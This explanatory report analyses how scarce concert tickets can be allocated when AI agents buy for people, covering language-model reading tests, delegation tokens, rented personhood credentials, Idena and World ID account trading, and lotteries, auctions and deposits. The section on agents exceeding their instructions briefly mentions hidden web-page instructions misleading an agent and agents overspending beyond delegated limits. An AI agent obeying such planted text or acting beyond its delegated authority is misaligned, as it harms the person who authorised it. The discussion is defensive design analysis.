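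Their main method is a reading test. The website's software chooses a hidden set of facts, such as names and quantities, inserts them into a long passage, and asks a question about it. The software can calculate the answer from the hidden facts, but the visitor has to work it out from the text. The facts change each time, so a script can't reuse stored answers.

Xu and Li gave eight language models and two simple scripts the same 100 questions about passages with a median length of about 820 words. The models gave 772 correct answers out of 800, or 96.5 per cent, and their individual scores ranged from 85 to 100. A script that looked for matching keywords got 21 right, and one that searched for fixed sentence patterns got 4. The keyword script would still pass after about five attempts on average if the website kept offering new questions. Xu and Li suggest removing questions that simple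 scripts can answer.

The researchers also tried to recognise agents by their behaviour. Twelve people, several scripts and three kinds of AI agent made 720 visits to a test website to shop for computer accessories. Some of the scripts imitated humans or agents. The researchers trained four classification programs on visits from two of the shopping tasks and tested them on visits from the third, using 40 features such as timing, scrolling and mouse movement. On average, the programs labelled 95.8 per cent of visits correctly. They recognised every human visit, though the test included only 24, from four people. All the mistakes were between scripts and agents. The same three kinds of agent appeared in training and testing, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method would recognise an unfamiliar one.

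A reseller's AI agent would pass the reading test because the test checks only whether a language model is being used. Xu and Li acknowledge that a malicious agent can pass, but say the test might still make large-scale abuse more expensive. In a ticket sale, the extra cost would be tiny. Answering a question took an average of 1,647 tokens, the units in which companies charge for language models. If a million tokens cost 1 dollar, a reseller could answer a question for each of 6,000 draw entries for about 10 dollars. Those entries would earn an expected 90,000 dollars before other costs.

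Xu and Li note that a client can use a model to pass the test and then hand over to a script, so the reseller may not need a model for the rest of the purchase. The venue could repeat the test more often, but honest agents would also have to pay for each repeat.

### Four buyers in one draw

The table shows how the venue's draw would treat four kinds of buyer. In every case, the venue has 1,000 tickets, and 4,000 other fans have one entry each.

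| Buyer | Test for a language model | Proof of authority | Entries under a limit of one per verified human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fan's AI agent | Passes | Valid | 1 |
| A reseller's 1,000 AI agents under one credential | Pass | Valid | 1 |
| A reseller's AI agents under 1,000 rented credentials | Pass | Valid if the credential holders sign | 1,000 |
| A simple script used by one fan | Usually fails | Valid | 1 |

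The language-model test gets this sale almost backwards. It admits both resellers and usually stops a fan whose script would take only one place.

A limit per verified human handles three of the four cases well. The reseller with one credential gets one entry, no matter how many agents it runs. According to Quartz, knowing that a thousand agents all trace back to one person makes a big difference. The fan's script also gets one entry, and the venue has no reason to object to it. A delegation token can limit a script as easily as an AI agent. AgentKit also doesn't check whether the software is AI. When part of the setup failed, the developer in Kyoto ran the underlying scripts by hand and still got the discount.

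The limit fails when the reseller rents 1,000 credentials from people who would not otherwise have entered. The reseller can then expect 200 tickets and a gain of 30,000 dollars before paying the credential holders. The venue correctly sees that 1,000 distinct humans have each authorised an agent to enter. Their entries look the same as an honest fan's because they differ only in who will end up with the ticket. The venue could ask buyers to sign a statement that the ticket is for their own use, but someone renting out a credential could sign that too.

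These schemes can therefore count the people behind a group of agents and confirm that each person gave permission, but they can't determine why anyone wants the good. A seller that cares about buyers' motives has to make resale less profitable, or make it harder to pay people for their claims.

### When one agent hires another

Maya's assistant might hire a specialist ticket agent from another company, for a fee of 5 dollars, instead of buying the ticket itself. The assistant is allowed to spend 120 dollars in total, so it should let the specialist spend at most 115. Engineers call this scope attenuation: an agent can pass on only part of its own authority. The venue deals only with the specialist, but it needs to trace the permission back through the assistant to Maya.

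South describes two ways to do this. The assistant can ask a central server for a new token with a lower limit. This keeps control in one place, but the agents have to contact the server each time. Or, if the token allows its holder to add restrictions, the assistant can add the 115-dollar limit itself and pass the token on. This suits agents from different companies but makes the token harder to cancel.

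Neither method solves the problem of unclear instructions. South and colleagues suggest that the hired agent should first reply with a precise list of the permissions it has inferred from its instructions. If it replies "one ticket, Friday, at most 115 dollars", the assistant can correct any mistake before the hired agent buys the ticket.

No widely used standard covers the whole chain from a person through several agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) compared ten standards and guidance documents and found that OAuth works well when a person authorises one agent, but has no way to verify a chain of several. Proposals are at an early stage. In August 2026, Zagarella submitted a draft, *Verified Human Root*, to the internet's main standards body. It describes how to record the verified human at the start of a chain, but leaves open how to verify that person.

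Hired agents also complicate purchase limits. A specialist agent that works for 500 fans should be able to enter the draw 500 times, so the venue must count fans, not agents. But AgentBook links each agent address to a single person, so the specialist would need a separate address for each client or a signature from each client's own agent. An agent that signs for a specialist could also sign for a reseller, and the venue would receive the same valid signature in both cases.

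### When an agent exceeds its instructions

A credential can show which agent is acting but can't guarantee what the agent will do. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, and that an operator can run many copies of it at once. Hidden instructions on a web page may also mislead the agent. The agent's signature remains valid in all these cases.

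If Maya notices something wrong, she can withdraw her permission. This works if the venue checks with her identity provider before every sale. But if her assistant has already passed a restricted token to the specialist, and the specialist has passed it on again, there is no reliable way to cancel every copy at once. South calls this problem largely unsolved, although new standards would let identity providers send cancellation notices to other services.

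For scarce tickets, even a fast cancellation may come too late, because the purchase takes seconds. Limits set in advance give better protection. South suggests restricting how many times an agent can use a credential, so that a permission for one purchase can't be used to make more. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, the agent can act alone within its limits but needs a person's approval for anything outside them. That approval is tied to a code computed from the exact details of the payment. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. The paper describes ChainIT's own system and gives no test results.

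If a wrong purchase goes through anyway, it may be unclear who has to pay. Under the law of agency, a person may be bound by a representative's actions if a reasonable outsider would think they were authorised, but South and colleagues say it is uncertain how this applies to AI agents. A delegation token would at least let the venue check what Maya allowed. South and colleagues also cite a law on electronic transactions that 49 US states have adopted. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to escape the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. If Maya and the venue had agreed to such a procedure and the venue skipped it, she might be able to cancel a Friday ticket bought in error.

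A refund would not necessarily restore her claim. The developer in Kyoto warned readers not to test the hat shop's discount service, because a single trial request would use up their only code. If Maya's agent enters the draw for the wrong night, it likewise uses up her only entry. While the draw is open, the venue could let her withdraw that entry and submit another, which would still give her only one chance. After the draw, though, the Saturday tickets will have gone to other people.

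## Renting and selling verified identities

Maya's neighbour Tom has a personhood credential but no interest in the concert. A reseller offers him 20 dollars to let its agent enter the draw in his name. If Tom agrees, the venue has to accept the entry even if the issuer has checked everyone perfectly, because he is a distinct human who has authorised it.

Credential renting means paying a verified person for the use of their claim to a scarce good. That person could also sell the credential outright by handing over the account that controls it, and the buyer could then use it in later sales. A one-per-person check doesn't prevent renting or selling, but it forces a reseller to find another willing person for every extra claim.

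*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging an identity system by what an attacker must pay for each identity after the first. Ideally, the first would be free and the second infinitely expensive. If people can rent out their credentials, a second identity costs whatever someone will accept for the use of theirs.

### What a rented claim is worth

If Tom's claim guarantees a ticket, perhaps because the venue has reserved one for every verified fan club member, the reseller can pay him up to the full margin of 150 dollars for it.

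In a draw where Tom has a one in four chance, his claim is worth 37.50 dollars on average, so the reseller can pay him at most that much in advance. If the reseller pays only when Tom wins, the maximum is again 150 dollars per ticket.

If the reseller has rented 1,000 of the 4,000 entries, it can expect 250 tickets and a margin of 37,500 dollars. Paying all 1,000 people 37.50 dollars each would use up that margin, and so would paying only the 250 winners 150 dollars each. Paying only winners takes less money up front, but a winner may decide to keep the ticket.

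Other costs lower these ceilings. If a resale site keeps 20 per cent of the 250-dollar resale price, the margin falls to 100 dollars and the ceiling for an advance fee falls to 25 dollars.

Tom could instead enter for himself and resell the ticket. Leslie and Sorensen estimate that the trouble of reselling is equivalent to a cost of 61 dollars for an ordinary fan. If that is true for Tom, winning would be worth 89 dollars to him, and his entry about 22. If the reseller has no such costs, both gain when he pays Tom an advance fee between 22 and 37.50 dollars. Tom may accept much less if he doesn't know what his claim is worth or can't spare 100 dollars for a ticket.

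Fans may also rent out their claims. Someone who would pay at most 180 dollars for a ticket gains 80 dollars by buying one at 100. If her claim is certain to win a ticket, she gains more by renting it to the reseller for 120 dollars and staying at home.

### From hired queuers to authentication farms

Brokers were paying people to queue for tickets long before anyone could rent a credential. Online, a bot can pass a puzzle meant for humans to a worker who solves it for a fraction of a cent, so the website correctly detects a human but then serves the bot.

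Adler and colleagues warn that "authentication farms" could defeat personhood checks in a similar way. People would use their credentials to verify accounts and then hand the accounts over to AI. If enough people did this, a credential would no longer be good evidence that a person was using an account.

They expect such farms to appear if a service lets people use one credential without limit. Limiting each person to one claim makes a farm much harder to expand. A puzzle solver can help many bots in a day, but Tom can supply only one entry per draw, so a farm needs 1,000 people to get 1,000 entries.

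### How agents reduce the work

A reseller with 1,000 rented claims also has to use them. Suppose each claim is worth *w* dollars on average, its holder receives *f*, and someone has to do work costing *h* to enter the sale and buy the ticket. The profit from *a* claims is

*a*(*w* − *f* − *h*).

If software costing *s* in total can do all the work, the profit is

*a*(*w* − *f*) − *s*.

When the reseller adds 1,000 rented entries to those of 4,000 fans, each entry is worth 30 dollars. If the reseller pays identity holders 15 dollars per entry and hired workers 10 dollars per claim, it makes 5,000 dollars. If it replaces the workers with software that costs 200 dollars in total, it makes 14,800 dollars. It could then pay holders 25 dollars per entry and still make 4,800 dollars, whereas with hired workers it would lose 5,000 dollars at that rate.

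Scripts could do much of this work before AI agents existed, but sellers tried to block them. A seller that accepts AI delegates can no longer reject an entry just because software submitted it. Delegation also makes renting safer for Tom. He can sign a permission for one sale instead of giving away his account, then rent out his claim again next week. He could also tell his own agent to enter every draw and resell what it wins, without a professional reseller.

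### Paid verification on Idena

Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, set out to give every verified person an equal vote and an equal share of its cryptocurrency rewards. To stay verified, members all over the world had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes, every one to three weeks. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studied the network up to May 2022. Bots failed to create false accounts during that time, and few people could solve the puzzles fast enough to keep even a second account.

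Idena's public records showed groups of accounts sending their rewards to the same address at the same time. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a pool of more than 500 people who either took part in exchange for local currency or found others who would. An Indonesian operator had more than 1,400 paid accounts.

An account earned a median of $14 per session for at most half an hour's work. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at about $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, so an operator could pay participants more than they would earn elsewhere and still keep most of the reward.

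In March 2021 Idena began to let operators group accounts openly, hoping to make the pools visible. But the change also let operators stop running separate software for each account. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22 to 61 per cent of the network, while independent accounts shrank from 62 to 27 per cent. By the end, 23 operators controlled at least 40 per cent of all accounts and about 48 per cent of the rewards. AI agents could bring similar economies of scale to rented ticket claims.

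The 40 per cent figure is partly inferred. All 31 of the largest pools showed signs that the operator held members' secret keys, but the researchers couldn't see private payments, and some members may have understood and accepted the arrangement. These uncertainties matter for judging whether operators exploited people, but much less for a purchase limit, because one operator controlled each pool's accounts either way. Nikulin co-founded Idena, and he and Berman held its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

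### The trade in World IDs

People have also bought and sold World IDs. In 2023 Gizmodo relayed a report by the news outlet BlockBeats that people in China were paying as little as 30 dollars for iris data from Cambodia, Kenya and a few other countries. World did not operate in mainland China at the time. The company said the black market dealt in verified World IDs, not iris scans. That is still a problem for ticket sellers, because a buyer could use a working World ID to enter a draw.

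Ordinary accounts can be much cheaper. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a survey of shops that sell accounts, lists one offering Gmail accounts from about $1.37. Another charges $30 to $70 for Amazon cloud computing accounts, so the price probably depends on what a buyer can do with an account as well as how hard it is to create.

In August 2024 Singapore's police arrested four men and a woman suspected of running a service that bought and sold World accounts and the cryptocurrency tokens that came with them. Three of the men allegedly recruited people to sign up, then paid them cash for their accounts and tokens, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024). Officers seized more than 200 mobile phones. The police were investigating seven people by September, according to The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly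 buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024). The suspected offence was providing payment services without a licence, rather than defeating a one-per-person limit. DL News quotes the deputy prime minister warning that third parties could misuse the accounts people sold.

The trade may have continued. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged that there was a black market in verified accounts. Analytics Insight's *ZachXBT Accuses Worldcoin of Biometric Data Abuse as WLD Falls* reports that he said the accounts sold cheaply on the messaging service Telegram. This is one critic's allegation and much weaker evidence than the arrests in Singapore.

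### A fresh face check

In response to sales and thefts of World IDs, World began testing a feature called Face Auth on 19 September 2024 (Haig, *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*). The user takes a selfie, and the phone compares it with an image from the Orb visit. The check runs entirely on the phone and is linked to the World app instead of the phone's own face recognition, according to the company's announcement in The Manila Times (2024). Someone who has bought an account should therefore fail the check even if they can unlock the phone.

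A face check makes outright sales much less useful, because the buyer needs the seller to come back for each check. It does less to deter renting. If a selfie takes Tom five minutes and he values his time at 20 dollars an hour, it adds less than 2 dollars to his price. Idena required more effort than that every few weeks, and operators still found people to do it.

How much the check burdens honest buyers depends on when the venue requires it. If tickets go on sale at noon and every buyer must take a selfie at that moment, the reseller needs 1,000 people standing by. But Maya must be there too, so she can no longer leave the purchase to her agent. If the venue accepts a selfie taken earlier, when the buyer authorises an agent, Maya can still send her agent, but Tom can authorise the reseller's agent in the same way.

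In a draw, the venue could ask only the winners for a selfie and give them two days to take it. Maya's agent could enter while she worked, and she could confirm at lunch. The reseller would have to bring back every winning holder, and each would now know that the claim was worth 150 dollars. Some honest winners would lose their tickets because they missed the deadline or the phone failed to recognise them.

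Biometric Update reports that World ID 4.0 can also confirm that the same verified human is present throughout an online session. This would detect a change of user partway through a purchase, but it wouldn't detect that a reseller is paying the verified person to stay for the whole session.

### Credentials that expire

A buyer who pays 30 dollars for a credential and uses it in ten draws pays 3 dollars per draw. At that price, a lone reseller competing with 4,000 fans would profit most by submitting about 10,100 false entries. If it could find that many sellers, it could expect to win about 717 tickets and make roughly 77,000 dollars in profit per draw. If each credential still cost 30 dollars but expired after one draw, the reseller's maximum expected profit would fall to about 1,700 dollars per draw.

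The price would probably fall, though, because Tom would be giving up less. On Idena, accounts lost verified status if members kept missing sessions, so operators paid people to attend.

An honest fan who enters two draws a year might have to repeat an Orb visit or a document check before each one. That is much harder for someone who lives far from an Orb. Adler and colleagues also warn that frequent checks may frustrate users, especially older people who are less comfortable with technology. Maya can still send an agent, but it can't enter if her credential has expired and she is too busy to renew it.

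### Penalties for the holder

Idena tried to make sales risky for the buyer. It locked 20 per cent of an account's earnings as a deposit, which the original owner could withdraw even after selling the account. Withdrawing it cancelled the account's verified status, so the buyer could end up with nothing. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that this discouraged outright sales, but operators could still pay people to keep verifying accounts that the operators controlled.

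A penalty can also fall on the person who rents out a claim. Adler and colleagues suggest that a service could suspend people who fail to deal with harm done by their agents, so that they can't verify any agent for a time. If the chance of getting caught is *q* and the penalty costs the holder *L* dollars, it should deter someone who cares only about money when

*qL* > *f*.

For a fee of 37.50 dollars and a 2 per cent chance of detection, *L* has to exceed 1,875 dollars. A ban from concerts would hardly affect Tom, since he doesn't go to them. He would have more to lose if many services required a credential and he could get only one. Adler and colleagues expect that a limit of one per person would raise the price of bought credentials for this reason. But a mistaken ban would also do more harm if the credential were more useful.

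Venues are likely to confuse rented entries with honest ones because the two look so similar. If 500 fans use the same specialist ticket agent, their entries may look like they come from a farm using rented identities. Maya could still send an agent, but the venue might mistake her entry for a rented one and ban her.

Penalties may also fall on people who didn't understand the deal. Idena displayed watermarks during its puzzles, partly to alert paid participants, but few of them left their operators. A video from an Egyptian operator showed children taking part, though it is unclear whether anyone paid them. Singapore's police have warned that people who sell a World account will be liable if someone else uses it for crime. This warning may deter someone like Tom, but punishing the account holder leaves the operator free to recruit someone else.

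### A limit on lifetime claims

A lifetime limit on the reserved tickets each person can win would cap a credential's total value to a reseller. With a limit of 20 tickets and a margin of 150 dollars on each, Tom's credential could earn at most 3,000 dollars.

Suppose the reseller enters 1,000 rented credentials in 50 draws a year, competing with 4,000 fans for 1,000 tickets in each. It can expect to win 200 tickets per draw, or 10,000 a year, which is ten per credential. Under the lifetime limit, the credentials would last about two years, so the reseller would have to replace about 500 a year. A limit of two tickets a year would be much stricter, because the reseller would need at least 5,000 people every year to win 10,000 tickets.

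A yearly limit would also be easier on most fans. Someone who wins one ticket a year would reach the lifetime limit after 20 years but would never reach the yearly one. A fan who follows a band from city to city would be restricted by either limit.

The difficulty is that sellers have to count wins across different sales, which ordinary nullifiers prevent. One solution would be for each winner's phone to compute a numbered code,

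*N* = *H*(*k*, *y*, *i*),

where *k* is the private key, *y* is the year and *i* is 1 or 2. Sellers would keep a shared list of used codes and reject repeats. Nobody could tell from the codes which two belonged to the same person, but the issuer would have to make sure that replacing a lost key did not reset the count. Maya could still send an agent under this rule. If it won a ticket for the wrong night, though, the mistake would use up half her allowance for the year.

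### A check when the tickets are resold

A reseller who rents many claims still has to sell the tickets, and Ticketmaster now checks identities at resale too. In an October letter to two US senators, Live Nation (2025) announced that each person or company, including brokers, could have only one Ticketmaster account. Any account that lists tickets for resale must have its own taxpayer number, and no broker may list more tickets than the purchase limit allows.

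A reseller with 250 tickets from rented claims would therefore need many different taxpayers to list them on Ticketmaster. But Live Nation says Ticketmaster handles less than 20 per cent of concert ticket resale, so the reseller can use another site. Under the rule, a fan can still buy through an agent, but if she falls ill, she has to provide a tax number to resell even a single ticket on Ticketmaster.

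## Queues, lotteries, auctions and deposits compared

How much a reseller can earn from rented claims depends on how the venue allocates its tickets. Suppose a reseller has rented 1,000 claims in the invented sale, and 4,000 fans have one claim each. The gap between the face price of 100 dollars and the resale price of 250 dollars is worth 150,000 dollars under any rule. The table shows who gets that margin, before the reseller pays the people whose claims it uses:

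| Sales rule | Reseller | Fans | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, if the reseller is fastest | 150,000 dollars | 0 | 0 |
| Draw | 30,000 dollars | 120,000 dollars | 0 |
| Auction at a single price | 0 | 0 | 150,000 dollars |
| Draw for 500 tickets, auction for the other 500 | 15,000 dollars | 60,000 dollars | 75,000 dollars |

### A race between agents

When the venue sells tickets first come, first served, a reseller with the fastest software can use all 1,000 claims before anyone else gets a ticket. Each claim then earns 150 dollars, compared with an average of 30 dollars in a draw with 5,000 entries. The reseller therefore has more reason to rent claims in a first-come sale than in a draw, even if the venue knows that every claim belongs to a different person.

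Even if every fan had an agent and 4,000 agents requested a ticket in the same second, the tickets would go to the fans whose agents responded first. An agent company could charge extra for speed, and a fan who stands to save 150 dollars has a good reason to pay. Fans who buy by hand would get nothing. The venue also has to verify every buyer before the sale opens.

In a lottery, the venue might collect entries for a week and pick the winners at the end. An entry on the last evening has the same chance as one in the first second, so Maya's agent saves her the trouble of entering but doesn't improve her odds. The venue has a week to check that each entry belongs to a different person, and it doesn't need to know whether that person or an agent submitted it.

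### How resellers sold free appointments

Public offices have tested these ideas against real resellers, because many offices give out free appointments online. The German Foreign Office asked economists for help after resellers began charging up to 500 dollars for visa interviews at its consulates. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2021) analyses the problem and proposes a remedy. The 2019 working version lists similar trades in driving-licence appointments in the United States and in hospital appointments in China, where resellers charged up to 50 times the official price.

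Resellers sold consulate appointments even though the consulates checked that the name on a booking matched the applicant's documents. They booked every slot under invented names and then looked for customers. When they found one, they cancelled a booking and instantly rebooked the slot under the customer's name. The consulates tried waiting before they released cancelled slots, but the resellers' software still booked them first.

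Forbidding name changes would not have been enough either. Hagenbach and Kübler (2021), in *Allocation of online appointments*, point out that if a reseller always takes every slot, applicants have to give the reseller their names in advance.

Under the proposed batch system, the office collects requests for a day or a week, accepts one per name and holds a draw. If someone cancels, the slot goes into the next draw. Suppose five people want four slots, so each has an 80 per cent chance. If one of them pays a reseller to apply for her, her chance is still 80 per cent, the same as if she had applied herself for free. If the reseller also enters five invented names, her chance falls to 40 per cent, and the reseller can't transfer any slots they win to her.

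A reseller could still threaten to flood the draw with requests unless somebody pays. In the economists' model, this threat earns the reseller little, because it has to stop flooding as soon as it has one customer to protect. A small deposit on each request would remove the threat.

### The laboratory test

Hakimov and colleagues tried both systems on 240 people in Berlin. Each group had one reseller and either five or three active applicants for four slots. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to an applicant. The reseller could pay 150 points to enter the market and then set a price. Each group played 40 rounds, and the table gives averages from the second half, when everyone had experience of both systems:

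| System | Applicants for four slots | Resellers who entered | Average gain of an applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 37 points |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | 55 points |
| Batch | 5 | 20.5% | 69 points |
| Batch | 3 | 7.5% | 74 points |

The gains take into account that one of five applicants has to miss out. Resellers made a profit only when five people raced for four slots, gaining about 23 points a round on average. They lost about as much when the same five people entered a draw.

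The resellers were clearly responding to the rules. Only about 15 per cent of them entered in the last rounds before the race returned, and 79 per cent entered once it did. All the groups played the systems in the same order, so the resellers might have become discouraged over time, but discouragement would not explain that rise.

Applicants in the race refused about a quarter of the offers that would have left them better off, perhaps to punish the reseller. Someone who urgently needs a visa would find it hard to refuse, so real resellers probably earn more than the ones in Berlin did. Slots in the race did go to slightly keener applicants, since only those who valued a slot highly would pay the reseller.

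For residence-permit appointments in France, Hagenbach and Kübler suggest collecting requests for a week and then holding a draw. Applicants could also rank the times that suit them, and the office would learn how many people it was turning away. Hagenbach and Kübler warn that resellers flooded the draws for Olympic and football World Cup tickets with entries and sold the tickets, because identity checks at stadium gates were not always reliable or even possible.

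### One price for the highest bidders

In a uniform-price auction, fans bid for several days, and the 1,000 highest bidders all pay the same price, which would be about 250 dollars in the invented sale. A reseller who pays the resale price makes no profit, and resellers made almost none from Ticketmaster's auctions.

The auction in Fu (2023), *Increasing Ticketing Allocative Efficiency Using Marginal Price Auction Theory*, charges every winner the lowest winning bid. In one example, three tickets have a minimum price of 20 dollars, and six people bid 35, 15, 40, 20, 25 and 20 dollars, in that order. First come, first served sells tickets at 20 dollars each to the people who bid 35, 40 and the first 20, and brings in 60 dollars. The auction sells them to the people who bid 35, 40 and 25, who each pay 25 dollars, and brings in 75 dollars.

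Fu argues that if each bidder wants only one ticket, everyone does best by bidding what it is worth to them. The proof treats anyone who bids exactly the final price as a loser, but one such bidder has to get the last ticket. The person who bid 25 dollars could have bid 21, still won, and paid 4 dollars less. Charging the highest losing bid instead of the lowest winning bid removes this incentive to underbid. With thousands of bidders, the two prices would be almost the same.

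If bidders bid what a ticket is worth to them, the losers value it at less than the auction price and have no reason to pay a reseller more. Resellers can still sell to people who change their minds or hear about the show late, so Fu calls the auction only a partial solution to resale.

An auction can work with a much weaker identity check than a lottery, because extra bids don't get anyone a cheaper ticket. Fu would still verify one person for each ticket, to stop a reseller from buying a large share of the seats and restricting supply. Ideally, bidders would also deposit the full amount of their bids.

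The auction takes the margin away from fans as well as resellers. Fu suggests returning some of the money to the winners afterwards, as long as they don't expect it. If fans expect 150 dollars back, a fan who would have bid 250 dollars will bid 400, so the rebate no longer helps.

### A draw for half the seats

The venue could put 500 tickets in a draw at 100 dollars, with one claim per person, and auction the other 500. If the auction price is 250 dollars, the venue earns 175,000 dollars instead of 100,000. The draw gives fans with little money a chance, while those who badly want to go can bid in the auction.

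The auction alone would bring in 125,000 dollars, more than the venue would get by selling every seat at face price, so the venue could even give the reserved tickets away. However, a reseller would earn 250 dollars on a free ticket instead of 150, so resellers would have more reason to rent claims.

Reserving only half the seats also means that an identity check too weak to protect all of them may be good enough. With 4,000 fans in the draw, an extra claim is worth 18.75 dollars instead of 37.50. If false identities cost 15 dollars each, the most profitable number for a reseller to buy falls from 2,325 to about 470, and the reseller's profit falls from about 20,300 dollars to about 800.

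The draw raises the auction price if winners can't resell. Suppose 1,000 of the fans would pay 250 dollars or more. About 125 of them win in the draw, and the other 875 compete for 500 seats, which pushes the auction price above 250. If winners can resell, some of the seats from the draw come back on the market and the price stays lower.

Most research on mixed systems like this concerns car licences. According to Hakimov and colleagues, some Chinese cities ration car licences by auction and others by lottery, and economists have compared both methods with a combination of the two.

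### What a deposit can do

A seller who can't check identities might ask for a refundable deposit with each entry. If the venue required 100 dollars, a reseller with 6,000 false entries would have to tie up 600,000 dollars. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, tying up that money for a week would cost about 1,150 dollars, or 19 cents an entry, compared with an expected gain of 90,000 dollars. The deposit would stop a reseller who couldn't raise the money, but it would also exclude a student without 100 dollars to spare.

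Odahara concludes that a seller should keep some of the deposits, and sometimes leave the ticket unsold, if some fans can't afford large deposits and the seller can't trust the number of accounts.

The main example has one ticket and two fans. Deposits in the model run from zero to one, and the figures here multiply everything by 100 dollars. The ticket is worth 150 dollars to each fan, but each can deposit only some random amount between 0 and 100 dollars. A reseller would get less than 150 dollars from the ticket but can deposit up to 100 dollars. Everyone decides at the same time. Only the person with the largest deposit, the leader, can win, and what happens next depends on the runner-up's deposit:

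- If it is low, the leader gets the ticket and a refund.
- If it is higher, the leader gets the ticket but loses the deposit.
- If it is very high, the leader loses the deposit and gets no ticket. Nobody else gets it either.

Rejecting a leader because someone else also made a large deposit helps screen out resellers, whereas an ordinary reserve price protects a seller against low bids. Suppose there are two fans and one reseller, and the leader has deposited 100 dollars. If the leader is a fan and the reseller stayed out, the runner-up is the other fan. If the leader is the reseller, the runner-up is whichever fan has more money. The larger of two random amounts tends to be higher than a single random amount, so a large runner-up deposit is a sign that the leader is the reseller.

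With *K* fans, the strength of this evidence is

*K*/(*K* − 1) × *F*,

where *F* is the share of fans who can't afford as much as the runner-up deposited. For two fans and a runner-up at 90 dollars, it is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. A runner-up of that size is 1.8 times as likely if the leader is the reseller as if the leader is a fan. At 25 dollars, it is only half as likely. Penalties at the top of the range therefore fall more heavily on the reseller than on fans.

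The cut-offs follow from making the reseller's expected profit exactly zero. Let *a* be a person's own deposit, *v* the ticket's value to the reseller and *w* its value to a fan, all in units of 100 dollars. For two fans, the seller starts keeping the deposit when the highest rival deposit reaches *q*, where

*q*² = max{1 − *va*, *a*/(*a* + *w*²/*v*)}.

The seller starts withholding the ticket when the rival reaches *qw*/*v*, if that is below the leader's own deposit. For a leader who has deposited 100 dollars, the results are:

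| Value of the ticket to the reseller | Runner-up for a ticket and refund | Runner-up for a ticket without a refund | Runner-up for no ticket | Sales in which nobody gets the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 dollars | Below 59 dollars | 59 dollars or more | Never | 0 |
| 95 dollars | Below 54 dollars | 54 to 86 dollars | Above 86 dollars | 2.9% |
| 120 dollars | Below 59 dollars | 59 to 74 dollars | Above 74 dollars | 9.5% |

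The last column covers leaders with deposits of any size, assuming that the reseller stays out.

In the 95-dollar case, a reseller who deposited 100 dollars would win the ticket 74 per cent of the time, for an average gain of 70.31 dollars. The reseller would lose the deposit 70.3 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 70.31 dollars, and so would break even. A fan with the same deposit faces one fewer rival and comes out about 84 dollars ahead.

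At 65 dollars, the prospect of losing the deposit is enough to keep the reseller out, so the seller doesn't have to withhold the ticket. Withholding starts to be worthwhile at 75 dollars.

At 95 dollars, the seller could still exclude the reseller while always awarding the ticket, but would have to keep fans' deposits more often. Withholding the ticket costs the two fans a combined average of 4.30 dollars but saves them 9.20 dollars in deposits, which raises their total gain from the sale by 4.7 per cent.

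If the resale profit is 120 dollars before any lost deposit, no deposit the seller is allowed to charge would deter a reseller that always won. Even if it never got back the maximum deposit of 100 dollars, it would still make 20 dollars.

In the model, an ordinary auction can also work badly for fans who are short of money. Although the ticket is worth 150 dollars to either fan, a reseller who values it at 95 dollars wins a second-price auction 90 per cent of the time if fans can't bid more than they could deposit.

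The conditions are restrictive, and Odahara uses ticketing to motivate the model but does not fit it to real sales. There is one ticket and one reseller, who wants only one unit and must commit before seeing the other deposits. Every fan values the ticket at the same known amount, which is more than it is worth to the reseller. In the invented sale, a ticket is worth 250 dollars to the reseller, and up to 3,000 of the fans would pay less than that. The seller must also know how fans' ability to pay varies. Even then, the reseller is only indifferent between entering and staying out, although any small cost of creating an account would be enough to keep the reseller out.

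The benefit of withholding tickets nearly disappears in larger groups. Across a range of cases with two fans, withholding tickets raised the fans' gain by up to 5.6 per cent, but with ten fans the largest improvement was 0.004 per cent. Organisers of a concert with thousands of fans would have no practical reason to leave seats empty for this purpose.

Fans would probably hate the rule too, because losers can forfeit their deposits. In the 95-dollar case, a fan who deposits 40 dollars loses the money and gets no ticket if the other fan deposits about 79 dollars or more. An artist who sells cheap tickets to seem fair would find that hard to explain.

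### Named tickets checked at the door

The batch system works for visas because the applicant has to turn up with a passport. A venue can copy it by collecting entries in real names, drawing 1,000 winners, selling them named tickets, checking everyone's identity at the door and refunding the face value to anyone who can't come.

A reseller who enters 6,000 invented names in this sale wins tickets that nobody can use. Renting real people to enter also fails here, whereas no online personhood check can stop it. If Tom wins a ticket for the reseller, the ticket carries Tom's name and the reseller's customer can't get in. The fans who attend get the entire margin that a reseller would have made.

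If the venue sold returned tickets to whoever asked first, resellers could use the consulate trick of returning a ticket in one name and having their software buy it back in the customer's name. Putting returned tickets into another draw, as in Courty's proposal for a central exchange, prevents this. The first sale has to be a draw too, because if tickets went to the fastest buyers, fans might pay resellers to buy for them in the fans' own names.

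Group tickets leave another gap. If each winner can bring three unnamed guests, a reseller can pay a winner to bring in three customers. To prevent this, the venue has to ask for all four names before the draw.

Checking documents adds little work at a consulate, where an official sees each applicant anyway. If each check took ten seconds, a 1,000-seat venue would need almost three hours of staff time, and a 60,000-seat stadium about 167 hours. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) reports that Hakimov and colleagues don't expect the batch system to work for concerts and major sports events if such checks are too burdensome. Organisers often announce identity checks and then avoid carrying them out, perhaps because they want a full house, and resellers tell their customers that the checks often don't happen.

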